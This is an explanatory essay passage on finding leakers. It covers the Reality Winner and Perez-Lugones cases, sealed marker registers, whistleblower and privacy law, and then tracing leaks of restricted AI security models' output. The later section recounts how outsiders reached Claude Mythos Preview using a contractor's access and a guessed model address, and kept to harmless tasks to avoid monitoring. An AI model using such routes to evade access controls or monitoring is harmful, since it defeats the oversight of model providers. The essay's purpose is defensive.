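Investigators can sometimes find a leaker without a marker by working out who had access to the material. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Garrick (2017), describes how the FBI and an American intelligence agency identified Reality Winner, a contractor at the agency's site in Georgia.

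On 30 May 2017 a news outlet contacted the agency about a top-secret report and gave it a copy. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested somebody had printed them and carried them out of the building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. The agency examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged e-mails with the outlet. On 3 June she admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report and mailed it to the outlet.

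Winner's e-mails to The Intercept were weaker evidence than they might seem. They concerned a podcast transcript, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. Suppose the leaker was one of the six, each equally likely at first, and that 20 per cent of leakers but only 5 per cent of innocent employees would have e-mailed the outlet from work. Finding that only Winner had done so raises the probability that she was the leaker from 17 to 49 per cent. Her confession was much stronger evidence. She pleaded guilty in 2018, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

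Garrick does not mention printer dots or any other marker. Someone may still have looked at the dots, because he did not claim to set out everything he knew. But the printing records had reduced the suspects to six without them. A marker would have been most useful at that point, since three differences, each with two versions, are enough to tell six printouts apart.

### Aurelio Perez-Lugones and the office printer

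Prosecutors accuse Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer for a government contractor, of passing classified reports to Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter. FBI agent Johnson (2026) sets out much of the evidence in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, and alleges that on 28 October 2025 Perez-Lugones took screenshots of a top-secret report, pasted them into a Word document and printed it.

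A printer log usually records a file's name, which in the Perez-Lugones case was an uninformative "Microsoft Word – Document1". But his employer could also retrieve copies of the printed pages, according to The Intercept's *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026). Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense* that he also removed his name from the headers of some documents before taking them out. His name would still appear in the employer's stored copy.

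The screenshots also created an accidental marker. The report ended with four bullet points, and Perez-Lugones had cropped the image so that one was illegible. Three days later the Post quoted the other three. This fits the allegation, but a reporter who had all four and quoted three at random would leave out the illegible one a quarter of the time.

The timing of the articles is stronger evidence. Johnson lists five articles, each published between one and six days after Perez-Lugones had printed or viewed the report behind it. If one in ten people with access had opened each report shortly before the article appeared, an innocent person would have a one-in-100,000 chance of having opened all five. This assumes that opening one report is independent of opening the others, but an analyst who covers the subject might read every one. Johnson alleges that Perez-Lugones searched for the reports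 without authorisation. If true, that makes ordinary work a less likely explanation.

These records could not show that he had sent anything to Natanson. The FBI watched him for almost four weeks and saw no meeting between them. On 8 January 2026 he let agents search his phone, where they found messages to her with classified files attached. CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he mishandled classified information* (2026) reported that a prosecutor told the court that he had admitted mishandling classified information, which falls short of admitting that he leaked it.

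A grand jury indicted him on 22 January on five counts of transmitting classified information and one of retaining it. These are allegations, and the law presumes him innocent. In May a judge ordered his release from jail to home detention, according to the Washington Post's *Judge orders release of contractor accused of sharing classified info* (2026).

Access records have gaps that a marker can sometimes fill. Perez-Lugones allegedly also copied information from his screen onto a notepad, which a printer cannot record. A changed figure would survive being copied by hand, but an intelligence agency can hardly give its own analysts false figures.

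### Sealing the register and fixing the rule

An accused recipient may suspect that the owner altered the register after the leak. To rule this out, the owner can run the register through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. The owner gives the code to an outside lawyer on a recorded date and keeps the register secret. After a leak, the lawyer can recompute the code from the register and confirm that nobody has changed it since that date. The owner should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because somebody who knows the recipients' names could otherwise guess the contents and check the guess against the code.

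A sealed register can still be wrong, so before the copies go out, a second person should read the markers in them and check them against the register.

Very few people should know what the register contains, because anyone who does can frame a recipient or help one avoid detection. Security staff can be a risk too. Cullum (2026) reports in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* that Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the American military's Defense Intelligence Agency, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. Perez-Lugones was a system administrator, a job that can include maintaining the records an investigator would rely on.

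The person who reads the marker in the leaked copy should not know which version went to whom, or whom the owner suspects. Once that person has written down the result, somebody else can open the register.

The owner should also decide in advance how many differences must match, how to treat illegible ones, and what to do if two recipients fit. Otherwise, an investigator who already has a suspect may keep changing the method until it identifies that person. Suppose a damaged copy can be read in five ways, each with its own 0.1 per cent chance of matching any given innocent recipient. If the investigator tries all five instead of one, the chance of at least one false match among 50 people rises from 4.9 to about 22 per cent.

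Before punishing anyone, the owner needs evidence for the last two links that does not come from the marker, and should hear the recipient's explanation. Mondaq's *Information Leaks* warns that acting too early can compromise both the investigation and later legal proceedings. But evidence can disappear quickly. Perez-Lugones and Natanson had set their messages to delete after a day. The owner should preserve logs and mailboxes immediately but wait before accusing anyone. A match alone may be enough to suspend someone's access temporarily, because that is easy to reverse, but it is not enough to dismiss them.

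### When the leaker is a whistleblower

A marker identifies which copy was leaked, but not whether the person who leaked it was selling secrets or exposing a crime. The law often treats the two very differently.

In the United States, legal protection for whistleblowers depends on what they disclose and to whom. The law protects federal employees who reveal wrongdoing, but for classified information it covers reports to certain officials, such as an inspector general, and not to the press. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected offence.

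*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies that use AI, notes that the current administration has generally reduced enforcement and put less emphasis on whistleblower rewards. The firm still considers whistleblower claims a significant legal risk, and recommends training staff on the protections for whistleblowers and documenting internal investigations well.

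The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if an earlier report to the authorities got no adequate response or the public is in imminent danger. It does not override rules on classified information.

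Trying to identify a whistleblower can lead to fines even if the attempt fails. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior employee. They failed, but in 2018 British regulators fined Staley £642,430, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million.

Many leaks have no legal protection, and a company may investigate the theft of its designs or customer data. But the owner may not know whether a leak is protected until after identifying the source. An independent lawyer could examine the leaked material and decide whether the law might protect the disclosure before anyone opens the register. This is harder with a canary token because the alert may include the recipient's name, so the owner would have to set it up to leave the name out.

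### Covert monitoring and journalists' sources

Under EU data-protection law, a register that links employees to their copies is personal data. The employer needs a legal basis for keeping it and normally has to tell staff what it collects and why.

The European Court of Human Rights, which also covers countries outside the EU, ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. Those courts should have asked, among other things, whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket, where the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and filmed for only ten days.

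By these standards, varied wording is fairly easy to defend. It doesn't record what recipients do, and the owner consults the register only after a leak. A canary token in a document is more intrusive because it can report when and roughly where every honest recipient opens the file, including at home. An employer can address much of this objection by telling staff that documents may contain markers, without revealing which documents or what kind of marker.

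Marking also makes it harder for reporters to protect a source, because the published words may identify the leaked copy even if they refuse to name the source. Reporters can reduce the risk by paraphrasing and by not showing the document to its owner when they ask for comment, though without showing it they will find it harder to check whether the document is genuine.

A leak inquiry can also expose people who have nothing to do with it. The FBI seized Natanson's devices on 14 January 2026, although prosecutors have not charged her or the Post, according to *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026). She had written about developing more than 1,000 government sources. Johnson argued that the devices might contain evidence and classified information that Natanson had not yet published. But according to emptywheel's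 *In Indictment of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, DOJ Proves It Didn't Need to Search* (2026), agents had already photographed the messages on Perez-Lugones's phone, so they needed nothing from her.

The Post called the seizure "outrageous" and said it was crippling reporting. A judge temporarily barred the government from examining the devices, according to The Independent's *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case tied to search of Washington Post*. The best argument that marking could sometimes protect journalists' other sources is that an owner who can trace a leak from its own records has less reason to seek a reporter's records.

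### Trust and deterrence

Recipients who discover that their copies differ may wonder what else the owner has changed. Varying only the wording or spacing limits the damage, but recipients may still resent being treated as suspects.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring at work slightly increased stress and did not improve performance. Employees had more positive attitudes when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive. These findings are only indirect evidence about marked documents, because the studies concerned the monitoring of people's work.

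Whether marking deters leaks is an open question. In the simulated bank described earlier, people who knew about the fake records behaved no differently from those who did not. The Perez-Lugones case suggests that a leaker may worry about detection and leak anyway. After sending Natanson photographs of documents, he allegedly told her that he was going quiet "just to see if anyone starts asking questions".

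A fall in leaks after a warning would be hard to interpret, because leakers might have started to paraphrase documents or describe them by telephone. A better test would be to warn randomly chosen departments and compare how often information from warned and unwarned departments became public in any form. The test would also need to include a count of reports of wrongdoing, since a warning that deters leakers may deter whistleblowers too.

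## Tracing leaks from restricted AI access

The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI give only approved customers access to their most capable models for computer security. These models can find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder could exploit), so they are as useful to criminals as to the people who fix the software.

If a customer lets an outsider use a restricted AI model or passes on something the model wrote, the company has to work out whose account or copy it was.

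### Who has access, and to what

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give organisations that maintain important software early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations. They could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June.

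Access can also end suddenly. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to a less powerful, more widely released version of Mythos. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and Dragos kept the preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those cut off. A register therefore needs each organisation's name and the dates it had access.

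Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access that security teams can now apply for. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and allows up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and allows up to 25 users. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

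OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, and only organisations can apply for it.

The content of a leaked answer may be a clue to the tier it came from. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of requests for advanced attack techniques, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2 per cent. But if Blue customers made fifty such requests for every one from Red customers, a leaked answer would be about equally likely to come from either tier.

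Writing style helps even less with Anthropic's models because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### What the companies record

Both companies monitor how customers use these models. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems check them for harmful content, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, and it forbids Daybreak customers from sharing or selling their access.

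Neither company mentions marking text to trace leaks in its published terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* forbid customers from removing signs of AI origin from certain synthetic voices, but contain no similar rule for text. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, applicants to restricted programmes may have to accept additional terms, which could cover marking. A company might also keep a marker secret, so the lack of a public clause is only weak evidence that it doesn't use one.

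A company that stores a model's answers can trace a word-for-word leak without any marker by searching them for the leaked passage. But if the passage surfaces six weeks after the model wrote it, Anthropic may already have deleted the stored copy.

The company may not hold some customers' answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a plan to let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems would still look for misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, but would send their warnings to the customer. To find the source of a leaked passage, Anthropic would presumably have to ask every customer, including the one that leaked it, to search its own records. OpenAI has announced a system that also monitors use without retaining prompts and answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement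 for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

The best argument for watermarking restricted models' answers is that the company could read the watermark without storing the original answer. A company could instead delete the answers and keep hashes of short word sequences from them, but customers who had asked for zero data retention might reasonably object.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the basic claim hard to doubt.

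The group met in a channel on Discord, a chat service, where members looked for information about unreleased AI models. Gizmodo reports that they used bots to search GitHub for clues. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group reportedly combined this access with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, and guessed the model's online location.

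The Next Web attributes the group's success to guessing the model's address from how Anthropic had named those of other models, while The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* stresses the contractor's credentials. The two accounts are compatible, since a valid login is little use without the model's address.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

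The public learned of the incident because someone in the group talked to a journalist. According to Gizmodo, this was the person who worked for the contractor. The reports don't mention Anthropic noticing anything in the two weeks before the story, although it may have done so and kept quiet.

The group used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they did this to avoid Anthropic's attention. A system that flags only dangerous requests would have missed this use. A watermark could have linked one of their websites to the contractor's account, but nobody would have had a reason to check an ordinary website for one.

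Decoy addresses might have worked better. If Anthropic had created four false model addresses that followed the same naming pattern as the real one, someone trying all five in random order would have had an 80 per cent chance of calling a decoy before the real model. The decoys would need to differ from the real address by several characters, so that an honest customer's typo would not trigger an alert.

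The incident also shows that the register should include suppliers as well as approved customers. The access came through a supplier to Anthropic and, as far as anyone has reported, not through a Glasswing partner. An investigator whose register listed only approved customers would have been choosing among innocent organisations.

### Where a marker could go

The table describes what a company could do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it uses these methods to trace leaked answers, although both issue customer-specific credentials.

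| Carrier | What a match would reveal | Capacity | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose in reports | The account that generated the text | Thousands of accounts in a few hundred words | Paraphrase |
| Names and comments in code | The account or copy the code came from | A million copies with 20 two-way choices | Software that renames variables and deletes comments |
| A different model name or address for each customer | Whose settings or instructions leaked | 2.8 trillion values with eight random letters and digits | The name need not appear in the model's answers |
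| Decoy address | That somebody is guessing addresses or following leaked instructions | The same, if each customer's instructions contain a different decoy | Nobody calls it, or an automatic scanner does |
| Documentation | Which customer's copy of a guide leaked | Depends on the length of the guide | Summary or paraphrase |
| Credentials | Whose key or login somebody is using | Practically unlimited | Theft and deliberate sharing look alike |

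In code, a variable can be called "buffer_size" or "buf_len" without changing what the program does. The name appears wherever the program uses the variable, so a single quoted line may reveal which name was chosen, but each variable provides only one choice however often its name appears. Names that other programs depend on can't be changed. Since detectors of statistical watermarks do badly on code, deliberately chosen names may be the better marker, though an AI assistant asked to tidy the file could remove them.

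OpenAI currently publishes one name for each security model, such as "gpt-5.6-cyber", which every approved customer uses. If each customer had a private name for the same model, a settings file posted on a forum would show which customer it came from. A leaked error message may already be traceable. OpenAI asks customers who report a failed request to include the request ID, and the company could presumably use an ID in a screenshot to find the account that made the request.

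An ordinary canary trap suits documentation. A company could vary the order of sections or the project names in the examples, and put a different decoy address in each customer's guide. It would then be able to trace a published guide to the customer who received it, and might be able to trace one that was leaked privately if somebody tried the address.

Credentials are the easiest carrier to manage because every customer already needs them. But if a team of 25 shares a key, the key identifies only the team. Anthropic is moving away from such keys. Its two higher tiers already require customers who connect directly through its developer console to disable them. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days, but will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. OpenAI accepts requests for its GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. This check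 would block a thief at home, and the failed attempt could raise an alarm, but it would not block an employee working from the office.

### Decoy tools aimed at copiers

An AI programming assistant gives its model a list of tools, such as one for opening files and one for running tests. Some reports claimed that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contained decoy tools aimed at people who record a model's work to train a copy. Those reports are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats its customers, because source code can contain features that are not switched on.

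A decoy tool could in principle act as a marker. If somebody trains a new model on recordings that mention an invented tool, the new model may try to use that tool. To identify which account the copier used, the company would have to give each account a tool with a different name. However, the original model might also try to use the invented tool while working for an honest customer, and fail at the task.

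### Forty organisations with 25 users each

Suppose a company gives 40 organisations access to a restricted model, with 25 users at each. Identifying the organisation takes six bits (2<sup>6</sup> = 64), and identifying one of the 1,000 users takes ten (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024).

The ten bits can also identify the organisation if the company numbers the users in order, one organisation at a time. For example, the user in seat 14 at organisation 23, counting both from zero, is number 23 × 25 + 14 = 589, or 1001001101 in binary. An investigator who recovers 589 from a leaked text divides it by 25, which gives organisation 23 and a remainder of 14, the seat number.

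Each bit could determine which of two interchangeable words, such as "lets" and "allows", appears in everything that user's account generates. But with a number this short, a single edit can corrupt it. If an editor changes the word that carries the last bit, 589 becomes 588, which belongs to a colleague. Changing the word that carries the first bit instead turns 589 into 77, which belongs to seat 2 at organisation 3. As with account numbers in a watermark, nearly every such error points to someone innocent.

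Suppose editing has a 5 per cent chance of changing each marked word. All ten bits then remain intact only 60 per cent of the time. The company could repeat the number three times, using thirty pairs of words, and take the majority for each bit. It would then recover the correct number 93 per cent of the time, but nearly all of the incorrect readings would point to the wrong user.

A better way to use thirty pairs is to give each user a random string of thirty bits and accept a match only if at least 27 agree with the leaked text. The right user still passes 94 per cent of the time. The chance that any of the 999 innocent users passes is about 0.4 per cent, so most texts too damaged to match the right user match nobody.

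The company can keep a register of organisations and numbered seats without recording employees' names, while each customer's administrator records who has which seat. Nobody at the company could then identify an employee without the customer's help. The weakness is that a customer embarrassed by a leak could name the wrong employee.

The design should also give strings to the company's own staff and contractors. With random strings, adding these people or enlarging the teams requires no extra pairs of words, though each additional person slightly raises the chance of a false match. At Anthropic's limit of 75 users per organisation, 40 organisations would have 3,000 users, and the chance of matching an innocent one would rise to about 1.3 per cent.

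Colleagues could discover the word pairs by comparing several of their reports, and then swap the words. A watermark with a separate key for each account would be harder to find because it doesn't use a fixed list of words.

### When someone posts the report unchanged

Suppose the user in seat 14 works for a bank and uses the model to write a report about a vulnerability in a widely used program. The report contains all thirty pairs, and somebody posts it online unchanged.

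All thirty bits match that user's string, and the chance that any of the other 999 users has the same string is about one in a million. If the leaker posts only an excerpt with ten of the marked words, on average about one of the others will also match by chance. The excerpt still narrows 1,000 people to about two, which helps an investigator but is far too weak to support an accusation.

The match leads to the account that generated the report, but the bank may have good reasons to share copies with others, such as the developers who have to fix the program. Anthropic originally agreed to confidentiality protections requested by Glasswing partners, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026). In May 2026 it began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code at their discretion, according to The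 Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Banks with access to Mythos have also passed findings to smaller banks without it, according to Quartz (2026).

A report with the AI company's marker for the bank could therefore have leaked from a small bank that has never had an Anthropic account. The bank could trace such leaks by marking each copy it sends out and keeping its own register of recipients. Investigators could then use the AI company's marker to identify the bank and the bank's own marker to identify the outside recipient.

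The person who leaks a report may not have broken any rule, because publishing a report after the fix is often normal practice. Quartz notes that partners still have to follow responsible disclosure conventions by allowing time for a fix and withholding details that would help an attacker.

Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm that uses the model for clients may give them only finished work that its staff have reviewed, so clients never see the model's unedited wording. The staff's edits weaken any marker in the prose.

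### When someone paraphrases it

Suppose the leaker rewrites the report so that ten of the thirty marked words survive and the choices in the other twenty places are effectively random. The investigator cannot tell which ten survived. The leaker's string will match the text in about twenty places, ten because the words survived and about ten by chance.

A match in 20 places is not enough to make the leaker stand out. An innocent user's string will agree in 15 places on average, and about 5 per cent of innocent users, or about 49 people, will match in 20 or more.

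A leaker who rewrites the report's prose may paste in the demonstration code unchanged, because rewriting code can break it. Any marked names in the code can still identify the account.

Stored answers are also more useful here than a marker in the wording. The company can search them by subject, for example for every answer about the faulty part of the program, even if the leaker changed every sentence. The search produces a list of accounts whose users knew about the vulnerability, and the investigator still has to find out which of them, if any, was the source.

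### When someone uses only the finding

An attacker who has learned about the vulnerability may break into a server without publishing anything. The break-in shows that the attacker knew about the flaw but not where they learned of it, because true details are the same in every copy of the report.

The investigator can list the people who knew about the flaw, including the user, colleagues, the program's developers and anyone they told. But the attacker's source may not be on the list, because someone else may have found the same flaw independently.

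This is increasingly likely as more people search the same software with similar tools. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system. Tom's Hardware notes that some older models can find many of the flaws that Mythos found, though more slowly. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

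Anthropic also reports scores on a test called CVE Rediscovery, named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 per cent without its safeguards. If the test measures how often a model finds known flaws again, as its name suggests, two separate searches could often find the same flaw. However, finding a flaw is easier when somebody has already chosen the right program to examine, and a model may have read about known flaws during training.

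Independent discovery can be likely even when each team has only a small chance of making it. If 200 teams each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in a given month, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 87 per cent.

Several matching flaws would be stronger evidence of a leak than one. By June, the first fifty or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, or about 200 each. Suppose an attacker uses five of them, and all five are on one partner's list. If the lists didn't overlap and the attacker had chosen at random from 10,000 vulnerabilities, the chance of all five being on the same list would be about one in six million.

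Attackers do not choose flaws at random, though. Someone who studies a single web browser will find flaws in that browser, and all of them may be on the browser maker's list even if nothing leaked. It is fairer to compare the list with the flaws in the same browser that the maker had not found. If the list contains half of the flaws that an outsider could find, all five of an attacker's flaws would be on it by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

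### Why a marker must not change the technical facts

A false detail would survive paraphrasing and could show up in an attack. If one customer's report named the wrong function in a program, an attacker who targeted that function would reveal whose report had leaked. But the customer's own engineers would also look in the wrong place.

The harm can be serious if, for example, a flaw affects a program up to version 4.3 and one marked copy gives the limit as 4.2. Anyone who trusts that copy and runs version 4.3 will wrongly think they are safe. Because partners may now share findings, the error could also reach people the AI company doesn't know of and cannot warn.

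Inventing a whole vulnerability is no better, because users would waste time checking it. Anthropic wrote in June that checking, disclosing and fixing the many flaws that models find had become the bottleneck in security. If each of the 1,000 users received one invented flaw and spent four hours ruling it out, together they would lose 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

The marker therefore has to stay out of version numbers, function names, severity ratings and instructions for fixing the flaw. A program that substitutes synonyms would also change the finding if it swapped "authentication" (checking who somebody is) and "authorisation" (checking what they may do). Safer places for the marker include the order of equally urgent items, ordinary connecting words, and the names of variables in demonstration code that nobody will install.

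A company can still plant something false as long as no defender relies on it. For example, a report could include a login to an empty test server, much like the logins Dragos planted in its prompts.
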